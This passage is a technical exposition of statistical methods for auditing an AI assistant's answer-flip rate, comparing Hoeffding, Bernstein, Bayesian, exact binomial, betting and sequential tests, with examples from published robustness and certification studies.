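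Drawing the accuracies from a uniform distribution also helps the Bayesian method, because its prior then matches the simulation exactly. Bowyer and colleagues tested this by drawing accuracies from other distributions while keeping the uniform prior. The Bayesian intervals became too wide at small sample sizes, but this problem faded quickly as the samples grew, and their coverage was generally at least as good as that of the normal intervals. One of the other distributions centred on an accuracy of about 17%, and further runs fixed the accuracy at 50%, 80% or 95%. An accuracy of 95% corresponds to a flip rate of 5%, so these tests provide little evidence about flip rates of 1% or less.

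A more informative prior could narrow the interval, as the X-ray contrast agent example showed. Bowyer and colleagues avoid such priors because they want the error bars to depend only on the benchmark results. They also warn that the best intervals require the true prior, which evaluators rarely know.

Bayesian methods are also convenient when the auditor compares two models. Suppose last year's assistant flipped five times in 100 draws and the new one flips 12 times in a separate 100. She can draw a few thousand pairs of flip rates from the two beta distributions and count how often the new assistant has the higher rate. With uniform priors, it does in about 96% of pairs. The middle 95% of the differences between the paired rates gives her an interval for how much the flip rate has changed.

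### When no answer flips

The normal interval fails when the auditor sees no flips. The observed rate is then zero, the estimated standard deviation √(0 × 1/n) is also zero, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. This would imply that the assistant never changes its answer, whether the auditor made 3 draws or 20. An assistant with a flip rate of 5% shows no flips in 36% of audits with 20 draws, so the interval covers the true rate in only 64% of them.

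With one flip, the interval has some width, but its lower limit is negative. With two or three flips, the lower limit is still negative in any audit with at least 14 draws. These problems also occur in published evaluations. Bowyer and colleagues computed intervals for a benchmark of 20 tasks in which language models had to spell out strings with 26 tools, one for each letter. Some of the normal intervals had zero width, and others extended beyond the possible range. The same happened with a 15-question mathematics competition.

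All the other methods give a sensible upper limit after 20 draws without a flip. Hoeffding's inequality gives 30.4%. The Clopper–Pearson limit is 16.8%, and the relative-entropy bound gives the same figure because with zero flips it reduces to the exact probability (1 − q)^n. Wilson's method and the Bayesian interval both give 16.1%. The exact limit calculated earlier for the same result is lower, at 13.9%, because it uses the whole 5% error probability on the upper side. A two-sided interval assigns half of it to the lower side, even though the lower limit is already zero when there are no flips.

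When the audit finds no flips, the Bayesian interval has a small flaw. It leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end, so it starts at 0.12% and excludes the possibility that the assistant is perfectly stable. The auditor can instead report the highest-density interval, which contains the most plausible values. Here it runs from 0 to the 13.3% limit given earlier for this prior.

### The case for the approximation in large samples

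Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works for benchmarks with thousands of questions. If the auditor observes 50 flips in 1,000 draws, again a rate of 5%, the normal interval runs from 3.6% to 6.4% and the Wilson interval from 3.8% to 6.5%. Few decisions would depend on the difference, and the normal formula is simple enough to work out by hand and easy to adapt for comparing models or combining results.

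They reply that an evaluator gains little by using the normal approximation. The alternatives perform no worse in large samples, and the slowest Bayesian calculation in their tests took 200 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the time it takes to run a language model on the questions. They decline to name a sample size above which the approximation becomes safe, because the answer depends on the situation. For a flip rate, it depends on the expected number of flips as well as the number of draws. If the true rate is 0.1%, an audit with 1,000 draws finds no flips 37% of the time, and the normal interval again has zero width.

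## How variance estimates reduce the number

Hoeffding's inequality requires 738 draws for a margin of five percentage points because it allows for the largest possible variance, 1/4. If the auditor knows that the variance σ² is smaller, she can use an inequality that goes back to Sergei Bernstein's work in the 1920s:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−nε² / (2σ² + 2ε/3)).

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ and solving for n gives

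n ≥ (2σ²/ε² + 2/(3ε)) × ln(2/δ).

The proof is the same as Hoeffding's up to the bound on the factor for a single draw, E[e^(s(X − p))]. Hoeffding's lemma bounds this factor using only the range of X. Bernstein's argument instead expands the exponential as a power series in X − p. The constant term is 1, and the first-order term averages to zero. Since X − p lies between −1 and 1, the average of each higher power is at most σ². The factor is therefore at most 1 + σ²(e^s − 1 − s), which is at most e^(σ²(e^s − 1 − s)). For s below 3, e^s − 1 − s is at most s²/(2(1 − s/3)), and choosing s = ε/(σ² + ε/3) gives the exponent above.

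For a flip rate of 5% (a variance of 0.0475) and a margin of 0.05, the first term in the brackets is 38 and the second is 13.3. Multiplying their sum by ln 40, or 3.69, gives 190 draws, about a quarter of Hoeffding's 738. At this margin, the saving shrinks as the flip rate rises and disappears at about 37%. Bernstein's inequality requires 522 draws at a flip rate of 20% and 787 at 50%, which is more than Hoeffding's.

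The first term, 2σ²/ε², reflects the ordinary scatter of the outcomes and quadruples when the auditor halves the margin. The second term, which only doubles, covers rare, extreme outcomes that add little to the variance but can still shift the average. At a margin of 0.01 and a flip rate of 5%, the first term makes up 950 of a total of 1,017, and the audit needs 3,751 draws instead of 18,445.

For flips, Bernstein's inequality adds little to the relative-entropy bound, which requires 179 draws in the same case. A flip's variance is p(1 − p), so an auditor who knows the variance also knows the flip rate, except for whether it is p or 1 − p. Bernstein's inequality is more useful for graded outcomes, whose mean does not determine their variance. Suppose the auditor records how far the assistant's probability of yes moves on each counterfactual, and the movements average 0.10 with a standard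 deviation of 0.05. Yes-or-no outcomes with the same average would have a standard deviation of 0.30. For a margin of 0.02, Hoeffding's inequality requires 4,612 draws, the relative-entropy bound about 1,750 and Bernstein's inequality 170.

### Estimating the variance from the same sample

The auditor rarely knows the variance in advance. In 2009, Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil proved a bound that replaces it with the sample variance V, the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean divided by n − 1. As Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, restate this empirical Bernstein bound, with probability at least 1 − δ,

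p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The first term after p̂ is smaller when the variance is low, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The second term depends only on n and δ. It shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, but its constant is large.

Most of that constant comes from estimating the variance. If the auditor knew σ, Bennett's inequality, a close relative of Bernstein's, would give a second term of only ln(1/δ)/(3n). But the sample variance may be too low. Maurer and Pontil show that with probability 1 − δ the true σ is at most √V + √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)). Replacing σ with this upper limit adds about 2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1) to the margin, which raises the constant from 1/3 to 7/3. Either bound can fail, so each gets half of the error probability, which changes ln(1/δ) to ln(2/δ).

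The bound limits the flip rate only from above. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) points out that the theorem doesn't support a two-sided interval with ln(2/δ). A two-sided interval needs the bound twice, at δ/2 each, so ln(2/δ) becomes ln(4/δ). This change increases the first term by about 9% and the second by 19%.

With five flips in 100 draws, the two-sided empirical Bernstein margin is 16.8 percentage points, of which the second term contributes 10.3. Hoeffding's margin is narrower, at 13.6 points. With 50 flips in 1,000 draws, empirical Bernstein gives the narrower margin, 3.1 points compared with Hoeffding's 4.3. For a five-point margin at an observed rate of 5%, the auditor needs about 490 draws, compared with 190 if she had known the variance. In the example of the moving probabilities, estimating the variance raises the requirement from 170 draws to about 710, and the second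 term accounts for nearly all of the increase.

In *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables*, Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026) note that two newer empirical Bernstein bounds for the mean match Bernstein's inequality with a known variance in large samples, and that these bounds were much narrower than Maurer and Pontil's in earlier experiments.

### Three bounds for an audit without flips

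If no answer flips, the observed rate and the sample variance are both zero, and only the second term remains. To conclude with 95% confidence that the flip rate is at most 5%, the auditor needs 7 × ln 40 / (3(n − 1)) to be at most 0.05, which requires 174 draws. The one-sided Hoeffding inequality, with ln(1/δ), requires 600 draws, and the exact binomial calculation requires 59.

| Flip rate to rule out | Exact binomial | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
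|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 88 | 150 |
| 5% | 59 | 174 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 862 | 14,979 |

The empirical Bernstein requirement stays about three times as large as the exact one. Hoeffding's grows with the square of the exact requirement, so at 1% it is 50 times as large. An auditor who counts flips should therefore use the exact calculation. Empirical Bernstein is for outcomes that don't follow a binomial distribution, such as changes in a probability or flips that carry unequal weights. Dietrich and colleagues use it for weighted failures of simulated vehicles, where they note that binomial limits no longer apply.

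### When the estimate makes the interval wider

Opoku and Banahene tested the trade-off between the two inequalities in an audit similar to a robustness audit. They asked whether language models do better on the published wording of a benchmark question than on new wordings with the same answer. For each question, they subtracted the model's average score on two rewordings from its score on the original (1 if correct, 0 if not). The difference lies between −1 and 1, which is twice the range of a flip, so both inequalities give margins twice as wide.

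The simulations covered 36 settings, which combined six shapes of distribution with two benchmark sizes and three sampling fractions, and ran 4,000 audits in each. The empirical Bernstein interval was narrower than Hoeffding's in 23 settings, and its width ranged from 0.40 to 2.17 times Hoeffding's. With 50 questions it was wider for every shape, because the second term of its margin alone is 0.417, while Hoeffding's whole margin is 0.384. With 100 questions the second term is 0.207 and Hoeffding's margin is 0.272, so empirical Bernstein is narrower only if the variance is below about 0.048.

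For flips, which range from 0 to 1, the same comparison gives a quarter of that variance. With 100 draws, the two-sided empirical Bernstein interval is narrower than Hoeffding's only if the auditor observes at most one flip. With fewer than 59 draws, it is always wider.

At 200 questions, the empirical Bernstein interval was 23% narrower than Hoeffding's for the low-variance distribution, but 62% wider when every outcome was either −1 or 1. On real data, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly all of the arithmetic problems in the benchmark GSM8K correctly, and only 16 of 200 problems showed any gap between wordings. The margin fell from 0.192 with Hoeffding's interval to 0.144 with the empirical Bernstein interval. Both intervals were conservative. In the simulations, the empirical Bernstein interval contained the true value in at least 99.98% of audits, well above its guaranteed level of 95%.

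An auditor can't compute both intervals and report the narrower one, because the chance that the reported interval misses the true value can then exceed 5%. Opoku and Banahene recommend fixing the rule for choosing an interval in advance. Their rule uses empirical Bernstein when fewer than 30 of the sampled questions show a gap, because the variance is low in that case.

Even the better of the two intervals has little power in small audits. With 100 questions, Opoku and Banahene's interval method never detected an artificial ten-point advantage for the published wording. A randomization test on the same data detected it in 77% of audits for GSM8K and 95% for ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The test repeatedly picks one wording of each question at random, treats it as the original, and checks how often the resulting gap is as large as the real one. Questions with the same result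 on every wording add nothing to the gap or to its spread, so they don't weaken the test. However, the test doesn't estimate the size of the gap. It also produces more false alarms when the rewordings are slightly harder than the original. A two-point difference raised the false alarm rate from about 4% to 11%.

### Betting on the next answer

Betting bounds adapt to the variance in another way. The auditor imagines a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the flip rate is below a limit α. After each counterfactual, the gambler's wealth changes by the rule

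new wealth = old wealth × (1 + κ(α − r)),

where r is 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise, and κ is the size of the bet, which the auditor must choose before she sees the answer.

With α = 5% and κ = 0.5, the wealth is multiplied by 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.025 if the next answer doesn't flip and by 1 + 0.5 × (0.05 − 1) = 0.525 if it does. If the true flip rate is exactly 5%, the average factor is 0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. At a higher flip rate, the gambler loses on average. By Markov's inequality, wealth that starts at one dollar and doesn't grow on average has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 dollars. If the auditor sees it reach 20 dollars, she can conclude with 95% confidence that the flip rate is below 5%.

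Without any flips, this takes 122 draws, since 1.025^122 is just over 20. The gambler loses almost half of the wealth with one flip, and winning it back takes another 27 unchanged answers. A larger bet needs fewer unchanged answers. At the largest possible κ, 1/0.95, each one multiplies the wealth by 1/0.95, so 59 are enough. This is exactly the binomial calculation for an audit without flips. But a single flip then reduces the wealth to zero, just as it would fail an audit that permits none.

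A good bet therefore depends on the flip rate. If the true rate is 1%, the wealth grows fastest on average at κ = 0.84 and reaches 20 after roughly 120 draws. The auditor doesn't know the rate, but she can set each bet from the answers she has already seen, raising κ when flips are rare and lowering it when they are common. The rule works equally well if r is a graded outcome between 0 and 1. When such outcomes vary little, she can bet more without risking a large loss, which is how the method benefits from low variance. The guarantee still holds if she checks the wealth after every draw, so she can stop the audit early.

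### A comparison on language-model outputs

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compared the Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein and betting bounds on real model outputs. The task was to choose a confidence threshold below which a model declines to answer, and to certify with 90% confidence that the error rate among the remaining answers stays under a target of up to 20%. The comparison covered 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target.

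| | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, targets up to 20% (of 716) | 51 | 72 | 80 |
| Certified, target of 30% (of 179) | 42 | 35 | 41 |
| Certified, target of 40% (of 179) | 57 | 48 | 55 |
| Share certified with a tenth of the data, targets up to 20% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 4.2% |

Most combinations failed under every bound because the models made more errors than the targets allowed. On one set of factual questions, the average error rate was 80%. At strict targets, the empirical Bernstein bound certified every combination that Hoeffding's inequality did, plus others, and the betting bound certified every combination that empirical Bernstein did. The betting bound's advantage was greatest when data were scarce.

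At targets of 30% and 40%, Hoeffding's inequality certified the most. If an answer is either right or wrong, an error rate near 30% means a variance near 0.21, close to the maximum of 0.25. The first term of the empirical Bernstein bound is then barely smaller than Hoeffding's bound, and the second term adds to it. A hospital that tolerates only a few flips would set a much lower target, where the variance is smaller and empirical Bernstein can do better.

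The comparison slightly favours empirical Bernstein because Kotte used ln(2/δ) in Hoeffding's inequality. A one-sided limit needs only ln(1/δ), so Hoeffding's margin was about 14% wider than necessary. The three-way comparison also omits the exact binomial limit, which would apply to the four of the eight datasets with right-or-wrong answers. All three bounds were cautious in practice. Over five random splits of the data, Kotte found that one in 261 combinations certified with Hoeffding exceeded its target on new data, compared with one in 361 for empirical Bernstein and one in 409 for betting. Up to one in ten would have been acceptable.

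### Disagreement between counterfactuals

So far the variance has only helped to estimate an average. It can also be the quantity the auditor wants to know, because pairwise disagreement is twice the variance of the yes-or-no answers. The sample variance has an equivalent form that shows the same connection in the data:

V = (1 / (n(n − 1))) × Σ (Xᵢ − Xⱼ)², with one term for each pair of draws.

If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, each squared difference is 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they agree. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the sample variance V is half the share of pairs that disagree. Suppose the assistant says yes to 16 of 20 counterfactuals and no to 4. Of the 190 pairs, 16 × 4 = 64 disagree. That share is 33.7%, so V is 0.168.

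Each counterfactual belongs to 19 of the 190 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. One more "no" answer would have raised the number of disagreeing pairs from 64 to 75. When the true share of "no" answers is 20%, the standard deviation of the estimated disagreement is 11 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for 190 independent pairs. The 20 draws give about as much precision as 18 independent pairs, so the auditor must plan with the number of counterfactuals, not the number of pairs.

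Maurer and Pontil's limit on the standard deviation also has a two-sided form. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true σ lies within

√(2 ln(2/δ) / (n − 1))

of the sample standard deviation √V. For a margin of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this requires 2,953 draws, four times Hoeffding's number for the mean. With 100 draws the margin is 0.27, and since σ can't exceed 0.5, such an interval excludes very little.

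Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas derive a sharper bound. How precisely a sample determines the variance depends on how much the squared deviations (X − μ)² themselves vary, where μ is the true mean. Maurer and Pontil's argument in effect replaces this second variance with σ², which is always at least as large. The new bound estimates it from the data. In large samples, the half-widths of the two intervals for σ² are approximately

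2 × √(2σ² ln(2/δ)/n) and √(2 Var[(X − μ)²] ln(2/δ)/n),

so the new interval is at most half as wide. For yes-or-no answers with a 20% share of no, it is 30% as wide, which corresponds to an elevenfold saving in draws. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas simulated three continuous distributions between 0 and 1, and their intervals were narrower than Maurer and Pontil's in all three.

An auditor with yes-or-no answers needs neither bound. The variance is q(1 − q), where q is the share of one answer, so she can convert an exact interval for q into one for the variance. If 20 of 100 counterfactuals get a no, the Clopper–Pearson interval for q runs from 12.7% to 29.2%. Pairwise disagreement is twice the variance, so its interval runs from 22% to 41%. Maurer and Pontil's bound gives 3% to 50% for the same data.

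The two bounds on σ are meant for scores, but they are loose when the scores barely vary, as with the toxicity scores of Prabhakaran and colleagues (a standard deviation of about 0.02). With 100 draws, the one-sided form of Maurer and Pontil's bound adds 0.25 to the observed standard deviation. At that sample size, the upper limit of Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas can't fall below 0.24 with their suggested settings. Both bounds must hold even if a rare counterfactual moves the score from 0 to 1, and 100 draws could easily miss such a counterfactual.

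### Planning from a pilot

Many evaluators estimate the variance in a small trial run, or pilot, and use it to choose the size of the full audit. With s for the standard deviation observed in the pilot, the normal approximation gives

n = (z × s / ε)²,

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 1.645 for 90%. If 5 of 64 pilot counterfactuals flip, s is 0.27, and a margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence takes 113 draws. The auditor then needs 49 more.

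Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, propose this method for benchmark scores of reasoning models, which vary from run to run because the models choose their words partly at random. In their procedure, an evaluator runs the whole benchmark 64 times, computes the standard deviation s of the 64 scores and puts it into the formula. If the formula gives a number below 64, she stops. Otherwise she adds the missing runs, recomputes s from all the runs and checks again.

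Zhu and colleagues applied the procedure to four models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series, with a margin of one percentage point at 90% confidence. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, 14 to 28 runs would have been enough. The mathematics competitions AIME 2024 and 2025, with 30 problems each, needed 69 to 116 runs, because a score averaged over 30 problems varies more than one averaged over 198. In the first 50 runs on AIME 2024, the smallest model's score ranged from 20% to 43%. The usual practice of using 16, 32 or 64 runs for every benchmark therefore gives very different precision on each.

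Zhu and colleagues checked the new estimates against averages from an earlier set of 64 runs. On the two competitions, three of the eight earlier averages fell outside the one-point margin. Some differences this large are expected because the earlier averages also have errors, and two such averages would differ by more than a point in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. But one difference was 2.7 points, which chance alone would rarely produce.

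The procedure fails when the pilot shows no variation. Benchmark scores nearly always differ between runs, but the pilot for an audit of a stable assistant may well contain no flips. Then s is zero, the formula gives n = 0, and the auditor stops with an estimate of 0%. Suppose the true flip rate is 2% and she wants a margin of one point at 95% confidence. She needs about 753 draws, but a pilot of 64 draws has a 27% chance of containing no flips, in which case she would stop there with an estimate that is off by two points, twice her intended margin. A pilot with only a few flips causes a milder form of the same problem, because the audit is most likely to end too soon when the pilot underestimates the variance.

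She can avoid this by planning with an upper limit on the variance instead of the observed value. After 64 draws without a flip, the exact 95% upper limit on the flip rate is 4.6%. The variance is then at most 0.044, and the formula gives about 1,680 draws for a one-point margin. This is more than twice what a flip rate of 2% would require, but less than a tenth of Hoeffding's 18,445. For scores, she can use Maurer and Pontil's upper limit on σ, which gives about 3,650 draws after a pilot of 64 identical scores. The upper limit can be too low, so an auditor who wants an overall error probability of 5% has to divide that 5% between the pilot and the final estimate.

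## Stopping the audit early

The hospital's fixed test allows at most four flips in 181 draws, so the auditor can safely stop at the fifth flip and reject the assistant. Also stopping to accept the assistant if none of the first 59 answers flips would change the test and raise the chance of accepting an unacceptable assistant.

### Why repeated checks break the guarantee

Under each of the five rules calculated earlier for the hospital's test, from no flips in 59 draws to at most four in 181, an assistant with a 5% flip rate passes at most 5% of the time. Suppose the auditor applies the rules in turn to the same growing sample and accepts the assistant as soon as it meets one. An assistant with a 5% flip rate passes at the first check 4.8% of the time, and the four later checks add 2.6, 1.8, 1.4 and 1.1 percentage points. In total it passes 11.7% of the time, more than twice the 5% limit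 she intended.

The error rate rises further with more checks. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), a paper on a method for evaluating game-playing agents, includes a simulation of 2,000 series of results in which the true effect was zero. A monitor computed an ordinary 95% interval after every hand from the 30th onwards and stopped as soon as the interval excluded zero. It falsely detected an effect in 1,227 of the 2,000 series (61%), and half of those detections came within the first 59 hands.

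The 5% chance of a false rejection applies to one sample size chosen in advance. As the sample grows, the estimate fluctuates around the true value, and each check is another chance to find it far enough away to cause a false rejection. If the auditor can keep sampling and checking without limit, she will eventually reject falsely. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) gives this as the classical example of a test whose chance of a false rejection tends to one.

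### Dividing the error probability over the looks

The simplest correction is the union bound, which the auditor also used for ten patients. The chance that at least one of several statements is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances of being wrong. If she plans five looks and allows each a 1% chance of error, her total chance of error is at most 5%. The rules then become no flips in 90 draws, one in 130, two in 165, three in 198, or four in 229.

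An assistant with a 1% flip rate passes at the first of these looks 40% of the time, and its audit takes just over 130 draws on average, compared with about 180 for the fixed test. However, the audit can take up to 229 draws, and it has a 6.5% chance of rejecting this acceptable assistant, compared with 3.6% for the fixed test.

The union bound is conservative here because successive looks share most of their data, so their errors tend to coincide. An assistant with a 5% flip rate passes an audit with these five looks only 2.7% of the time, although the hospital would have tolerated a 5% chance of passing it.

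An auditor who doesn't want to limit the number of looks must divide δ into shares that never total more than δ, however many looks she takes. She can give the j-th look 6δ/(π²j²), since the sum of 1/j² over all j is π²/6. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) divides its error budget this way over successive segments of a run. If she looks after every draw, the shares shrink so quickly that an audit without flips takes 290 draws to rule out a 5% flip rate, instead of 59, so it is better to space the looks out.

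### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s, allows a check after every draw at much lower cost. The auditor compares how well the two flip rates explain what she has seen. After k flips in n draws, the ratio of the probability under 5% to the probability under 1% is

R = (0.05/0.01)^k × (0.95/0.99)^(n−k).

Each flip multiplies the likelihood ratio R by 5, and each unchanged answer multiplies it by about 0.96. With both error probabilities at 5%, the auditor rejects the assistant when R reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, accepts it when R falls to 1/19, and otherwise tests another perturbed input.

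With no flips, R falls to 1/19 after 72 draws and the auditor accepts. Each flip delays acceptance by 40 draws, so she accepts after 112 draws with one flip and 152 with two. She rejects if two flips occur within the first 8 draws, three within the first 48, or four within the first 88.

The test remains valid under constant checking because R behaves like a gambler's wealth in a fair game, as in the betting bounds. If the true flip rate is 1%, the average factor per draw is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1. Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses for the same purpose, extends Markov's inequality to the whole history of such a game. The chance that the wealth ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. A boundary of 19 gives an upper bound of 5.3%, slightly more than the hospital allowed. A boundary of 20 lowers the bound to 5% and raises the flip-free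 requirement from 72 draws to 73. Even with 19, the actual error rates are no higher than intended. By exact calculation, the test rejects an assistant with a 1% flip rate about 3% of the time and accepts one with a 5% rate 5.0% of the time.

The number of inputs the auditor saves by stopping early depends on the true flip rate. The table compares Wald's test with the fixed test, which can also stop early if a fifth flip occurs.

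| True flip rate | Wald's test, average draws | Fixed test, average draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72 | 181 |
| 1% | 113 | 180 |
| 2.5% | 158 | 156 |
| 5% | 79 | 99 |
| 10% | 30 | 50 |
| 20% | 13 | 25 |

Stopping early saves many draws when the assistant is perfectly stable or very unstable. The saving disappears at a flip rate of 2.5%, where flips raise R about as fast as unchanged answers lower it. About a third of audits at that rate run past 181 draws, and the test sets no upper limit on how long an audit can run.

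Stricter error probabilities increase the number of draws needed in the middle range. If the hospital wanted both error probabilities at 0.1%, the sequential test would need an average of about 720 draws at a flip rate of 2.5%, by Wald's approximation, while a fixed test would need about 600, by the normal approximation. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error probabilities has a smaller average sample than the sequential test, but their theorem covers only the two flip rates named in the test, here 1% and 5%.

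*AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's test to AI agents that pass or fail a task. In its example, a developer wants to distinguish a 90% pass rate from an 80% one, with error probabilities of 5% and 10%. The paper's formulas give an average of about 54 trials at either rate, roughly half of what a test with a fixed number of trials needs. The worked example instead reports 52 and 34, and the 34 overstates the reduction in trials.

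### Confidence sequences

Wald's test ends with a verdict on two flip rates. An auditor who wants an estimate as well can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with

P(every interval in the series contains p) ≥ 1 − δ.

A 95% confidence sequence has at most a 5% chance of ever missing the true rate, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing it at each sample size separately. With a confidence sequence, the auditor can therefore check the results as often as she likes, stop for any reason and report the current interval.

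Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, a method for testing image classifiers, use an adaptive form of Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate lies within

ε(n) = √[(0.6 × ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8) / n]

of the true value when sampling stops, whatever rule decided the stopping point.

The formula applies a union bound over groups of sample sizes. Each group ends at 1.1 times the size at which it began, and the k-th group gets a share of δ proportional to 1/k^1.09. These shares have a finite sum, which accounts for most of the constant 24. The number of groups grows with the logarithm of n, and the margin depends on the logarithm of that number, so unlimited looking widens the margin by a factor that grows very slowly with n.

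The margin for an audit that can stop early is still considerably wider at the start than the margin for a fixed sample size. With 100 draws and δ = 0.05, the adaptive margin is 24.0 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for Hoeffding's inequality at a fixed size. To reach a margin of five points, the adaptive audit needs 2,432 draws and the fixed-size audit needs 738.

Whether stopping early is worthwhile depends on how far the flip rate is from the limit. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the rate is above or below 5% and stops when the interval lies entirely on one side of it. If the observed rate settles at 43.8%, the highest that Young and Matthews found, she can stop after 38 draws. At 9.9%, the lowest they found, she needs about 2,530, and at 6% about 63,000. If the rate is exactly 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that she never gets an answer. She needs a cap on the number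 of draws and a third verdict, "undecided", for audits that reach it.

The adaptive Hoeffding margin also fails to narrow when the variance is low, as with the older inequality. An audit without flips needs the full 2,432 draws to show that the rate is at most 5%, where the simple bet described earlier needed 122. *CELEUS* (2026) uses such bets to build confidence sequences for benchmark scores, keeping each possible score until the winnings from betting against it are large enough to rule it out.

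Some confidence sequences are only approximately valid. In *AV-AIVAT*'s simulation, a sequence based on an empirical Bernstein bound never raised a false alarm over 5,000 hands, while one that relies on a large-sample approximation raised a false alarm in 10.4% of the series.

### Image classifiers and text-to-image models

Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend used their margin to decide how many altered versions of a picture to test. They rotated, blurred or recoloured the picture at random and tested whether the classifier would fail on fewer than 5% of such changes. They counted a change as a failure if it moved any class probability by at least half the gap between the two most likely classes, even if the classifier's answer stayed the same. After each sample, the method certifies the picture if the observed failure rate plus the margin is at most 5%, and refuses if the rate minus the margin is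 above 5%.

They ran this with an error probability of 10⁻¹⁰ on four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The average number of samples per picture ranged from 2,420 to 9,950, depending on the classifier and the type of change. Blurring took the fewest samples on all four classifiers because it caused many failures, and the method could reject the clear ones quickly. The method could certify at most 30% of the blurred pictures.

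Certifying an image took many samples, however stable the classifier was. At this error probability, the margin doesn't fall to 5% until 6,913 samples, even if none of them fails. An exact binomial test with a sample size fixed in advance would need 449, so much of the sample count comes from the bound rather than from the difficulty of the question.

On 500 small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the method left 14 undecided at a cap of 10,000 samples, while an earlier sampling method left 82 undecided. The paper acknowledges the practical drawback that a sequential procedure is hard to run in parallel. An auditor with a fixed plan can send all her counterfactuals to the model at once.

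*ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2024) applied the same inequality to text-to-image models. It adds random typos to a prompt and tests whether at least 80% of the misspelled versions leave the distribution of images unchanged. It checks the lower limit on that share after each misspelled version and passes the prompt once the limit reaches 80%. It never stops early to fail a prompt, so a "fail" verdict at the end of the budget can also mean that the result was inconclusive.

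The ProTIP audits used roughly 50 to 350 misspelled versions per prompt. In one example, ProTIP stopped after 78. An audit using Hoeffding's inequality with a fixed sample of 50 wrongly failed the same prompt, and one with a fixed sample of 200 passed it but used 122 more versions than ProTIP. A fixed sample of 100 gave results similar to ProTIP's, but an evaluator couldn't have known beforehand that 100 was about right.

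These counts are probably too low. With natural logarithms, which the theorem requires, the margin after 78 draws is above 20 percentage points at any confidence level, so the lower limit can't reach 80% even if no draw fails. At 95% confidence, a pass requires at least 146 draws. The derivatives in the supplement, *Probabilistic Robustness Verification on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, contain factors of ln 10, which suggests that the calculations used base-10 logarithms. That would make the margins about a third too narrow.

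ProTIP also stops early within the test of each misspelling. To decide whether a misspelling matters, it compares two sets of generated images in up to five stages. Its thresholds come from a method used in clinical trials, where statisticians spread the allowed error probability over several interim analyses and account for the data those analyses share. Because of this overlap, the five stages can test at levels between 1.5% and 1.9%, instead of the 1% an even split would give, and still keep the total at 5%. For one prompt, this procedure found 347 of 400 misspellings harmless, 246 of them at the first stage.

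Stopping early makes the audit less accurate, since the test has a 30% chance of missing a change of the size it was designed to find. These misses make the model look more robust than it is, and the outer procedure's confidence level doesn't account for them.

### Early stopping for language models

Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) also use emergency triage as their motivating example in *CITE*, where they ask a model the same question repeatedly. The evaluator names an answer before sampling, and the procedure can certify that it is the model's most frequent answer. The chance of ever certifying wrongly is at most a chosen level, here 5%, no matter when she stops.

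CITE divides the 5% equally among three statements. The first is that the named answer appears more often than its closest rival, which CITE tests with a bet. The gambler's wealth grows by a fixed fraction when the named answer appears, shrinks by the same fraction when the rival does, and must reach 60 (3/0.05). CITE averages over several bet sizes because the best one depends on the unknown shares. The other two statements are a lower limit on the named answer's share and an upper limit on the share of any answer that hasn't appeared yet. The lower limit must exceed the upper one so that a common but still unseen answer can't overturn the result.

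On ER-REASON, a set of emergency-room cases, CITE certified at least 98% of Qwen3-30B's most frequent answers after about 12 samples on average. A fixed-sample method that corrects for many possible answers certified only 11%, even with 256 samples or more. The number of samples CITE needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap in frequency between the two leading answers, and it averaged 234 in a simulation meant to resemble a language model's answers. When Ota and colleagues deliberately named the runner-up as the answer to certify, the highest rate of false certification was 5.2%, within simulation error of the target.

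An auditor could use CITE on independently drawn counterfactuals by naming the base answer in advance. A certificate would rule out the case in which the original vignette's answer differs from the most common answer among the counterfactuals. With yes-or-no answers, it shows only that the flip rate is below 50%, which is why a dozen samples can suffice. Ota and colleagues also state that a certificate doesn't show that the answer is medically correct.

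Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, proposes a simpler rule for evaluating models that write software: run the evaluation a minimum number of times, then continue until the 95% interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. In his case study, one run meant attempting all 164 programming problems in HumanEval, and the interval for the average score had to be at most one percentage point wide. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite met the target at the minimum of 30 runs, and the more variable Qwen2.5-Coder 7B needed 67.

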